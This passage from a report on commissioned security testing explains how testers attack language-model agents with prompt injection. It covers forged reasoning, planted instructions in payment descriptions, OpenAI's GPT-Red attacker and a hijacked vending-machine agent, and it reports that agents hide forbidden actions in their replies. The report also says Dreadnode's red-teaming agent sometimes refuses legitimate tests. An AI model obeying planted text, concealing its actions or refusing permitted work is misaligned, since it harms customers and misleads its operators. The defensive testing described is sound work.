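The tests lag behind the attacks. Attempts to fool ID.me in 2020 already included deepfakes, but FIDO did not add deepfake videos to its tests until August 2023, and it still leaves out the most sophisticated ones. FIDO expects to revise its levels as knowledge of attacks spreads, but deepfake tools can become cheap faster than a committee can revise a document. Certificates already issued also do not change when an attack gets easier.

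The narrow scope of the tests seems a more serious problem. An impostor who injects a video avoids everything a presentation attack test measures, so a face check that accepted no masks in the test may still accept his video. He could also do without a video by putting his own photograph on a forged identity document in the victim's name. The face check would then correctly find that the two faces match and that he is alive. FIDO tests forged-document detection in a separate programme, and a company can buy a certified face check without a certified document check.

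The product may also have changed since the test. ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. On iBeta's list, Alibaba Cloud's ID Verification passed Level 1 as version 1.3.0 in June 2025 and Level 2 as version 5.0.0 in November. The two letters therefore don't show that version 5.0.0 still rejects all the simple photographs that version 1.3.0 rejected. FIDO's certificate for iProov names one version and is valid until January 2028, and the company will probably release others before then. According to FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation*, FIDO has a policy on recertification, but a customer still has to check which version it is running.

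If the buyer is using the same version and device that the laboratory tested, a letter or certificate can save the buyer from paying someone to hold up photographs again. The money is better spent on attacks the laboratory did not try. For the invented card processor, whose impostor controls his own phone, that means injecting video into the processor's app, presenting forged documents, and checking whether the employees who review applications notice.

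## Testing language models and agents with hostile instructions

An attacker spoofs the card processor's support agent by prompt injection, since the agent has no camera or sensor. The attacker can put the hostile instructions directly in the chat, or indirectly in an attachment or web page that the agent reads later. An honest customer's question can trigger an indirect attack.

### Why one stream of text misleads a model

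A programmer can protect a database from injected commands by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equally strict separation. The software around the support agent joins the processor's instructions, the customer's message, any retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning into one long text, with markers that show where each part came from. Developers train models to put the operator's instructions before the user's and to treat text from a tool only as information. But models learn this ranking from examples, so it can fail like any other learned behaviour.

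Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated why marking text by its source fails. They wrapped identical passages in different markers and trained a classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which marker a passage had. They then took a conversation about gardening and marked all of it as the user's words, including passages that the model had originally written as its own reasoning. The classifier still gave those passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and only 2% of being the user's, because the style of the text affected the model's internal activity more than the marker did.

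Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload the file. The command alone worked in 0 to 2% of attacks on most models and 26% on the weakest. Adding a few lines of forged reasoning in the model's own style raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. In a similar experiment with harmful requests, they reworded the forged reasoning but kept its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that style causes much of the effect. A tester therefore learns very little about a model from trying one hostile instruction in one style, because the same request may fail as a blunt command and work when it reads like the agent's own notes.

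### Hijacking an application and misusing a model

Testers who try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison are looking for a different weakness, called a jailbreak. In that kind of test, the user wants the harmful answer, and the tester checks whether the model will give it. In a security test of an application, the user or the operator is the victim, and the harmful act may look so ordinary that a filter for dangerous content would not catch it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which an attacker plants text in a marketing email so that an assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

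The two kinds of test overlap in method, since forged reasoning works for both, and a seller can run both with the same tools. But the seller still needs to report the results separately, because a model that never explains how to make a poison might readily email one customer's payment records to another. The processor's objective is to keep those records private, so a jailbreak test is at best a secondary purchase for it.

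### The OWASP procedure, applied to the support agent

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. In July, when the draft was open for public comment, NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described what each phase involves.

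The processor has already done most of the planning by agreeing on an objective, a threat model and a failure criterion. In reconnaissance, testers work out how the system is built. They can sometimes infer which family of models it uses from how it refuses unsafe requests. Testers who already know how the system is built can skip most of reconnaissance.

Mapping takes more thought. The testers list every text the agent reads and who is able to write it.

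| Text the agent reads | Who can write it | Who sets off the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | Any customer | The attacker |
| Attachments | Any customer, or whoever sent the customer the file | The attacker, or an honest customer who passes the file on |
| Payment records | The shop, through its name and the payment description | A customer who asks about the payment |
| Help articles | Employees with editing rights | Any customer whose question leads to the article |

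The processor's threat model has a gap because it assumes an attacker with an ordinary customer account. Such an attacker cannot write the descriptions in payment records, but the owner of a small online shop can, and the processor has many such clients. The testers should ask to add a dishonest shop owner to the threat model before they start. They also list what the agent may do. It reads outsiders' text, sees private records and can send emails, a combination that the PCI Security Standards Council advises against.

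Testers can begin the exploitation phase harmlessly by using a copy of the agent and planting a marker instruction in each of these places. Each instruction asks the agent to do something pointless that it would never otherwise do, such as adding a nonsense label to the customer's support ticket. Each place gets its own label. A second tester, posing as an honest customer, then asks an ordinary question that leads the agent to the planted text. If a label appears on the ticket, the testers know which source's instruction the agent followed. A label is better than a code word in the reply, because an agent might quote the word while warning the customer about a suspicious instruction, without having followed it.

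A successful marker shows that a source can steer the agent, but the agent may still refuse to do anything serious. The testers therefore test the agreed failure criterion next, by trying to obtain the records of a second test account. They should also give the agent attachments and payment records with nothing planted in them, because an agent that ignored every attachment would resist all attacks of this kind but couldn't help a customer who sends in a receipt.

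The testers need a record of the full contents of every tool call, since the agent may not mention in its reply what it did. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had made the forbidden call, and a language model separately scored whether the final reply hid it. For the processor's criterion, a program would search the replies and outgoing emails for the second account's details.

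One attempt per source is not enough to measure the risk, so testers repeat each attack and vary its wording, style, language, format and position in the document. Attacks also succeed much more often when the attacker learns from failures. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), researchers let an automated attacker revise its attacks on agents that manage customer data. It succeeded about 37% of the time at the first iteration, over 85% within three and nearly always after ten.

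In the persistence phase, the testers open a fresh conversation from another account and check whether a label from the earlier conversation appears. If it does, the hostile text has entered the agent's memory or its documents and can affect people who had no contact with the attacker. To assess impact, the testers establish how many customers' records the attack could reach and whether it needs an employee's mistake to work. The reporting phase, as NeuralTrust describes it, includes the attack success rate, the false alarm rate, and a measure called pass@k, which in an attack test is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. For remediation, the testers pair each working attack with a way to detect it and save the attack so the processor can rerun it after every update.

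The procedure resembles the Council's test of the clothing retailer, and a conventional tester could follow most of it. The mapping differs most, because a network diagram shows which machines can connect to the agent but not whose words it reads.

### What human attackers achieve

Public competitions come close to having dozens of skilled people attack an agent for weeks, which would give a better idea of its weaknesses than testing by one small team. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one in late 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts at indirect prompt injection on 13 models, across 41 scenarios. Of these, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario,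 gave no sign of it in its reply.

Every model failed at least once, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even low rates matter because an attacker with a free account can try again. If attempts were independent, twenty at 8.5% would give an 83% chance of at least one success, while at 0.5% it would take about 200 to reach 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn and some scenarios are harder than others. Still, successes in the competition kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

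Unlike a real outsider, the attackers saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they got only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over a longer exchange. Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. I think this is too optimistic, because a stronger attacker later did much better in the same scenarios.

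An earlier competition on the same platform did allow longer exchanges. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) includes a conversation in which a participant got a medical assistant, over several turns, to look up and disclose another patient's records. The processor's failure criterion describes the same event with payment records instead of medical ones.

Human attackers are especially useful against new defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applied adaptive attacks to published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, much as Tramèr and colleagues had done with image classifiers. According to Dziemian and colleagues, these attacks easily got past defences whose developers had reported an attack success rate of zero. Ye and colleagues cite the paper for its finding that human testers reached a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect scores on standard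 tests. If a seller says that a filter stopped every known injection, the buyer therefore learns little about its security until someone who knows how the filter works has attacked it.

### Why saved attacks lose their value

Competitions produce thousands of working attacks, and replaying them is the easiest way to test a model. Dziemian and colleagues kept 2,679 attacks from their competition as a fixed test set. Fixed sets make tests repeatable and suit routine checks after an update, but they become outdated quickly because developers train their models to resist published attacks, or attacks very like them.

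OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, a model it released in July 2026, show that a fixed set of attacks can mislead a buyer into thinking nobody can hijack a model in the tested scenarios. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) replayed human attacks from the competition, and the model resisted all of them. But an automated attacker that wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario succeeded in a little under 4% of its attempts.

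### How OpenAI trained an attacker

The automated attacker was GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections in its other models. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI had announced automated attacks on its browser agent, but GPT-Red is a much larger effort. Training it took about as much computing as the equivalent stage of training for OpenAI's recent commercial models.

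GPT-Red learned by competing against models that were learning to resist it. In each round, Wallace and colleagues give a defending model a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and choose one place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a single search result or the body of an email. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender send out private data. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises the attack until it settles on a final version or runs out of time. Automatic checks reject final attacks that break the rules, for example by altering something a real outsider could not touch. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack works, while the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing its task. The training program then adjusts both models before the next round.

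In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks that worked against that defender. Using many defenders forced GPT-Red to look for each one's weakness. Wallace and colleagues also found that revising one attack worked better than making the same number of unconnected attempts. A human tester with a limited number of queries could apply this too.

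OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, compares GPT-Red with human attackers. In a copy of the competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. The comparison does not control for effort, because the competitors chose which scenarios and models to attack, and some barely tried, while OpenAI set GPT-Red to work on each scenario. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

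An ordinary model's results may be more useful to a buyer. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could try its attacks on the target first. On ten other tasks, which involved stealing data from a coding agent, it kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but got stuck on the harder ones. OpenAI is not releasing GPT-Red, so the processor's testers can't use it, but they could get some of the benefit by letting an ordinary model try its attacks on a copy of the support agent.

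OpenAI ran a similar test on a real target, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. To get the price cut, it added false details to a message to make it look as if it came from a trusted administrator. The agent had no reliable way to check who was writing, a problem that conventional software solved long ago with logins and permissions.

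According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, GPT-Red is weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation and at attacks hidden in images. A support agent holds conversations and opens attachments, so the processor should spend its human testers' time on these attacks. No outside group can repeat OpenAI's measurements, because OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defenders and graded the results.

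### Who discovered the forged reasoning

OpenAI credited GPT-Red with inventing a kind of attack that plants false reasoning for the target to adopt as its own. After MIT Technology Review published this, Ye and colleagues told the magazine that they had come up with a very similar attack at around the same time. Their work had formed part of a winning entry in a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find flaws in one of its open models. OpenAI added an acknowledgement of the concurrent work to its paper, but said that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first described theirs in a blog post, a claim supported only by OpenAI's own statement.

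Two groups found the attack independently, one of them without OpenAI's resources. That matters more to a buyer than which group found it first, because a criminal could have found it too. The case also weakens the argument that automated attackers find things people cannot.

### Dreadnode's test in three hours

GPT-Red belongs to one developer, but companies also sell automated testing. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent made by their company, Dreadnode. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses attacks from a library, runs them, scores the answers and writes the report. In their demonstration, one operator tested Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, against 68 goals. The agent carried out 674 attacks in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

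The goals were requests for harmful or biased content, such as ransomware or a phishing email, so the exercise tested whether the model would help a user do harm, not whether an outsider could take over an application. The framework includes attacks on agents' tools, but the case study gives no evidence of how well they work.

Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, or 573 findings from 674 attacks. But they also report that 401 attacks fully succeeded, 20 partly succeeded and 253 ended in a refusal. The full and partial successes add up to 421, which is also the number of findings rated medium or worse. The other 152 findings are rated low, so the 85% appears to include 152 attacks that the model refused. Without them, the rate is 62%. Each attack involved about 11 tries on average, so neither figure is the chance that a single hostile message works.

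The paper acknowledges several limits. The agent may misunderstand the operator or choose poor attacks, and nobody has formally compared its choices with an expert's. The language model that scores the answers can make the same kinds of mistake as the model under test, and in this study one model both wrote the attacks and judged them. No library covers every attack. A full assessment would take days instead of hours.

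In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda adds that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, manipulation that depends on context, and systems with little history of attacks. He also says that the agent sometimes refuses to build a legitimate test because its underlying model misclassifies the operator's goal as harmful. The choice of attacking model therefore matters, and a report should list the goals that the agent refused to test, because readers could otherwise assume that the target had resisted those attacks.

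Because such a test is fast, a firm like the processor could run it after every change to its agent, not just once a year. But somebody still has to read the results. Dreadnode's agent labelled 232 findings critical in one afternoon, and a small security team would need much longer than that to check which were real.

### Why published resistance rates are not comparable

A buyer choosing a model for a support agent can't tell from the developers' own figures which model best resists prompt injection. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 alone produced very different numbers.

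| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share counted as failures by the model |
|---|---|
| Human attacks saved from the competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in a copy of the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Direct attacks with forged reasoning | About 4% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| Strong attacks and kinds of task kept out of its training | 11% to almost 50% |

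The 0.05% comes from OpenAI's post, the "under 23%" comes from MIT Technology Review, and Wallace and colleagues report the rest. All of these figures could be accurate. The last row includes some grading errors, and OpenAI deliberately put the most successful attacks there. That row also best represents an attacker with new ideas.

Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist injections mainly because they have memorised familiar patterns, without really tracking where a text came from. The gap between the first row and the last fits that view, since GPT-5.6 resisted all of the old attacks but did much worse against unfamiliar ones. But it still resisted at least half of the attacks in each unfamiliar group, so its training has taught it something that carries over to new cases.

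Dziemian and colleagues mention that Anthropic has evaluated models with a different automated attacker, Shade from Gray Swan. A 1% success rate for Shade is not comparable to a 1% success rate for GPT-Red. The number of tries and what counts as one try affect the success rate just as much as the choice of attacker. The 8,648 successes in the competition are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that participants chose to submit for judging. The share of scenarios in which at least one attack works is usually higher still.

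The tests also used different settings. Most models in the competition ran without step-by-step reasoning, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with a high level of reasoning. OpenAI's automated exercise left out the safeguards that a finished product would have, so a real attacker might succeed less often than GPT-Red did. A developer can also lower a model's failure rate by making it refuse more requests. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not decline, but buyers can check this only by testing the model on their own tasks.

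The competition avoided several of these problems by testing 13 models in the same scenarios under the same rules. It hid the models' names so that participants could not single out a famous one, and most models faced 130 to 160 attackers. Even so, effort was uneven, a few skilled people accounted for many of the successes, and developers have since replaced most of the models.

The processor can make a fairer comparison by running a copy of its support agent on each candidate model, with the same instructions and tools, and giving the testers the same number of attempts against each. If one model discloses a customer's records in 3 of 500 attempts and another in 30, the first is the better choice for this agent, though it still fails the processor's criterion of no disclosures.

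## Judging the results, fixing faults and testing again

After the testers report on the support agent, the card processor has to decide which findings need fixing and how much the failed attacks should reassure it. Both decisions depend on details that a one-page summary usually leaves out, such as how many times the testers tried and who decided whether an attempt had worked.

### One finding in full

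Allahbakhsh and colleagues list nine pieces of evidence that a finding about an AI system should contain. The table gives all nine for an invented finding, in which the testers played a dishonest shop owner, whom the processor had agreed to add to the threat model. They attacked a copy of the agent that could send email only to mailboxes they controlled.

| Evidence | Entry for the support agent |
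|---|---|
| Threat model | The owner of a small shop that uses the processor, with no employee login and no sight of the agent's instructions |
| Operational objective | The agent does not give one customer's payment records to anyone else |
| Influence surface | The payment description, which the shop writes and the agent reads |
| Adversarial scenario | One tester plants instructions in a payment description; a second, posing as the customer, asks the agent about that payment |
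| Induced behaviour | The agent emails the customer's recent payments to the shop owner |
| Objective violation | Payment records reach somebody other than the customer |
| Reproducibility | 14 of 200 fresh conversations, against 0 of 200 with an ordinary description; model version, instructions, settings and tool permissions attached |
| Operational impact | Affects any customer who buys from the shop and asks about the payment; no employee sees the email and nobody can recall it |
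| Remediation | Let the email tool write only to the address on the customer's own account; treat text from shops as untrusted; test again |

The attack worked in 7% of conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 11%. The 200 ordinary conversations make it unlikely that the agent leaks records without an attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject descriptions such as "the model was fooled" because they leave out who could carry out the attack and what it would achieve.

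They also sort results into five classes. This result is a confirmed penetration. If the attack worked only under particular settings, such as when the agent may write to addresses outside the customer's account, it would be a conditional penetration. If the planted text made the agent add a nonsense label to a ticket but never disclose a record, the result would be classed as behavioural susceptibility, meaning that an outsider can steer the agent but has not yet made it violate an objective. The processor should still follow up on such a result, since a more persistent attacker might get further.

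The fourth class, non-security model failure, covers errors with no feasible attacker behind them. The name can mislead. Suppose the agent confuses two customers with the same name and shows one of them the other's payments. The customer whose payments were shown has lost as much privacy as in an attack. Anyone who hears about the error could then use it as an attack by opening an account under another customer's name. The fifth class is no observed penetration under the tested threat model.

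### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance *p* of working, the probability of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. The true success rate could still be above 1%, but then 300 attempts in a row would all fail less than one time in 20.

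A rate below 1% may sound safe until somebody keeps trying. If the true rate is 0.2%, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 300 attempts at the same success rate, the testers would see no success about 55% of the time. The test is therefore more likely than not to miss an attack that a patient criminal would probably complete. Lowering the upper bound on the success rate to 0.2% takes about 1,500 failures in a row.

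The bound also covers only the kinds of attack in the sample. Three hundred messages with planted commands in English provide no statistical evidence about attacks that use forged reasoning, Spanish or text inside a picture. More attempts of the same kind would lower the bound but wouldn't extend it to these other attacks.

The assumption that attempts are independent is often wrong too, and not only because real attackers learn from their failures. If the testers turn off the model's randomness and send one message 300 times, they have made roughly one attempt. Similarly, 300 rewordings of a single idea may all fail because one filter detects the idea.

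Targets also differ in how easily they break. An average success rate of 1% might mean that every target has a 1% chance of breaking on each try, or that 1% of targets always break and the rest never do. After 100 tries on each target, the attacker would have broken 63% of them in the first case and 1% in the second. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that this variation can reverse the ranking of two attack methods as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a jailbreak method that makes simple random changes to the text had a lower success rate than a rival method on a single try but a higher one by 15 tries.

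Feng and colleagues use the spread to predict what a larger number of tries would achieve. They make *n* tries on each target, estimate from the results a number α that describes how many targets are nearly unbreakable, and calculate

share broken after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n tries) × (n/N)^α

If 100 tries break half the targets and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that 1,000 tries will break about 80%. In the experiments, predictions for 1,000 tries based on the results of 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. A tester could use such predictions to avoid sending hundreds of thousands of messages. But the estimate applies only to the attack, model, judge and set of targets that produced it, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't learn from earlier tries.

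A report of no successful attacks becomes misleading when people shorten it. The testers might write that 300 attempts to plant instructions in English-language attachments failed against the September version of the agent. Someone then writes in the processor's board papers that "the agent resisted prompt injection", leaving out the date and the fact that these attempts did not cover payment descriptions or other languages. A salesperson then tells shops that the agent is secure. Allahbakhsh and colleagues allow only the testers' wording, because a result of no observed penetration applies to the tested scenarios under the stated assumptions.

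### What a success rate has to state

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The researchers who ran the comparison allowed the new method 392 answers per request and counted a success if the answer their scoring model rated highest was harmful. They judged the older method on one answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the 89% and 31% figures measure different things.

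Repeating a plain request many times can succeed almost as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2, an old Meta model, and sampled 50 answers to each with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, though that study used a different judge.

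*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a target as broken only if every try succeeds. Over ten tries, an attack that works half the time would score 99.9% if one success is enough and 0.1% if all ten must succeed. The stricter rule measures how reliable an attack is, which matters to a criminal who gets one chance. If attackers can retry freely, the target's owner needs to know how often at least one try succeeds.

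The dishonest shop owner gets a new target each time a customer asks about a payment, and usually only one try at each. If 200 customers ask, he can expect about 14 sets of records. Someone who attacks through his own chat account can try all night, so the processor would need to know the chance that at least one of those tries succeeds.

A success rate means little unless the report states whether it is a share of tries or of targets and how many tries the testers made on each target. The reader also needs to know what the attacker could see and change, which model version the testers attacked, and who or what judged success.

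A poor definition of harm can also make an attack success rate misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues checked one set of requests that included ten that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, and they thought only one clearly did. A model that answers the other nine has done little or nothing wrong, but the test would count each answer as a successful attack.

### When the judge makes mistakes

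Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of replies, so testers often have a language model decide which attacks worked. If that judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes, then on average

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

If a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and mislabels 5% of failed ones as successes, a true success rate of 1% appears as almost 6%, and most of the reported successes are mistakes. Errors can also distort a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge misses more failures than it falsely reports in the first system and does the reverse in the second, the first appears to fail 46% of the time and the second 60%.

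Two studies from 2026 disagree about how bad automated judges are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges with human labels on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Even their unanimous verdicts were not reliably right, so taking a vote among several judges doesn't solve the problem. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for attempts wrongly counted as successes.

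*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better results for six judges on two other sets of human-labelled replies. The best judge agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. The HarmBench classifier, which both studies tested, scored 88.3% on Mu's first set. In the coin-flip study, its accuracy on replies to undisguised requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another.

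The choice of replies probably explains much of the gap. The coin-flip researchers asked people to label only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so their figures measure accuracy on hard cases rather than everyday ones. Mu's sets are small, with 400 and 330 replies, and each comes from a paper that also proposed one of the judges. A judge can also have high overall accuracy but be wrong about many of the successes it reports. In Mu's second set, where 78% of the attacks had failed, one judge was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real.

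Both studies concern jailbreaks, where people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Checking replies for the test customer's details is easier, but the program that does this could still miss details that the agent translated or spelled out in words. Someone should therefore read a random sample of the replies, including those the program marked as safe, and the report should give the program's error rates on that sample.

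### Scoring severity

Most security teams rank faults with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its base score depends on how an attacker reaches the fault, what access or help he needs, and how far the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score covers part of the shop owner's attack, since disclosing payment records damages confidentiality. But it has no entry for a success rate, so an attack that works in 7% of conversations can receive the same score as one that always works.

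*OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an unsigned summary page, criticises CVSS for treating a vulnerability as a fixed property of code. The same weakness in the same model is far more dangerous in an agent that can send email than in one that can only chat. CVSS is also poorly suited to scoring an attack whose only effect is to mislead an employee, like the false summary in a security operations centre.

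OWASP proposes a score for agents that starts from CVSS 4.0 and adds ten factors that can amplify the risk, such as the agent's autonomy and the range of its tools. A threat multiplier and a mitigation factor then adjust the result. Version 0.8, from March 2026, lists ten core risks in descending order of severity, as assessed by experts. The shop owner's attack would fit the first (tool misuse), the second (access control violation) or the last (goal and instruction manipulation), so two assessors could easily give it different priorities. The document also includes a caveat about ordinal scales, on which 4 is worse than 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so arithmetic on such ratings can look more precise than it is.

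Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider severity scoring for AI systems an unsolved problem. They want a score to reflect how reliably the attack works, how much authority the system has, whether anyone can reverse the action and what other controls could stop the attack. Until a scale does this well, a sentence describing the risk is more useful to the processor than a number alone: "About one in 14 customers who ask about a payment to a dishonest shop could have their records stolen, and nobody would notice."

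### Repairing a model

A developer can't fix a learned model by correcting a faulty line of code, as in ordinary software. If the developer retrains the model on the 14 conversations in which the attack succeeded, it may learn to ignore texts that resemble them but still follow the same request when it is worded in another style.

| Repair | How the fault can return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | An unfamiliar kind of attack | 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, on average, for defended image classifiers; no decline for GPT-5.6, by OpenAI's own account |
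| Input filter | Rewording, another language, text in an image | Honest messages that the filter blocks |
| Reduced permissions | Misuse of an action the agent may still take | Tasks the agent can no longer complete |
| Human approval | A misleading summary that persuades the employee | Staff time and slower service |

The processor has to measure the last three drawbacks itself, because they depend on its customers and staff. If 10,000 customers write in each day, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of messages would turn away 100 honest customers. An employee who spent 30 seconds approving each of 2,000 emails a day would need almost 17 hours. Retraining may not be available, since a firm that rents its model depends on the supplier to do it.

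For this finding, reducing permissions is the best first step. Ordinary software can restrict the email tool to the address on the customer's account, and no wording in a payment description will change that. Part of the model fault then becomes a code fault, which the processor can patch and check. But the agent still reads the shop's text, so a shop owner who can no longer receive the records might instead make the agent tell customers to confirm their card details on a fraudulent website. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore expect one finding to need several controls, some that limit what outsiders can feed the model and others that limit what it can do.

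Human approval may not stop an attack, because an employee who sees only the agent's summary is relying on the system that the attacker has manipulated. Approval is a stronger safeguard if the screen shows the actual recipient and records, and if the employee has the time and authority to refuse.

### When to test again

After the repair, the testers should first repeat the original attack. If it still worked 7% of the time, the chance of 50 attempts all failing would be only about 3%, so 50 failures are fairly good evidence that the repair helped. They are weaker evidence that it removed the fault, because 50 failures in a row would still happen about 17% of the time if the repair had only halved the rate. The testers then need to attack the repair itself, knowing how it works, since adaptive attacks have broken many defences that stopped earlier attacks. They should also give the agent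 ordinary tasks to check whether the repair has made it worse at them.

Later changes to an agent can make a good test result invalid. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list new model versions, revised instructions, added tools, altered permissions, changes to the documents the agent retrieves, and the gradual growth of its memory. PCI DSS requires a new test after a significant change but lets the firm decide what is significant, so the processor should include the changes on this list in its definition. It could rerun its saved attacks after every small edit and order new attacks when the model, tools or permissions change. A newly published kind of attack is also a reason to test, even if the agent has not changed.

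The supplier may change the model without telling anyone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excludes commercial models partly because developers often update or withdraw them without notice. A test report may therefore describe a version that customers can no longer use. The processor can ask for a contract that provides a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and can record the version that the supplier's service returns with each answer.

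The processor can also watch for changes by sending the same 50 saved attacks and some ordinary questions to a copy of the agent every night. If an update brought back the 7% weakness, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one attack would succeed on the first night, assuming independent attempts. The saved attacks might not exploit a new weakness, so the processor should also call the testers back if the agent's answers to the ordinary questions suddenly change.

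## What commissioned tests of AI systems have found

Commissioned testers have found serious faults in many kinds of AI system, including some that let outsiders obtain refunds or private data. Published accounts rarely cover how hard the testers tried or whether the owner fixed the faults. Most of these accounts come from companies that sell tests or make the tested products.

### How many firms test their AI systems

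In 2020, hardly any organisations commissioned tests of their AI systems. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the people responsible for building models and for security at 28 organisations, and asked whether the organisation secured its machine learning systems. Three said yes, 22 said no, and three government bodies gave no usable answer. Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, reports this as three of 28 organisations having conducted security assessments, but the question was broader. A firm can secure a model without having anyone attack it, so even fewer may have commissioned attacks. Most of the organisations were in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and finance, where one would expect more testing than elsewhere.

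The interviews suggest why testing was rare. Many security analysts assumed that the popular machine learning libraries had already withstood such attacks, and one customer of a cloud service expected the provider to supply robust models. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One engineer did ask, "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?" A penetration test is meant to answer that question.

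Recent surveys give much higher figures, but they count different things. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The 64% includes 24% that assess a tool only once, and an assessment need not involve an attack. In Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), 66% of organisations said they regularly assessed the security of their generative AI products, with penetration testing as one form of assessment. (One heading in the report says only a third do, but the report's figures show that a third do not.) HackerOne (2026) found that 66% formally test at least 61% of their AI systems. Cobalt and HackerOne both sell security testing.

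The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* found that only 24% of businesses that use, are adopting or are considering AI have security measures for its risks. Some of these businesses may not have deployed AI yet, and the survey includes very small businesses, which seldom order penetration tests. Large firms with security departments may well assess their AI systems routinely, even if most small firms do nothing.

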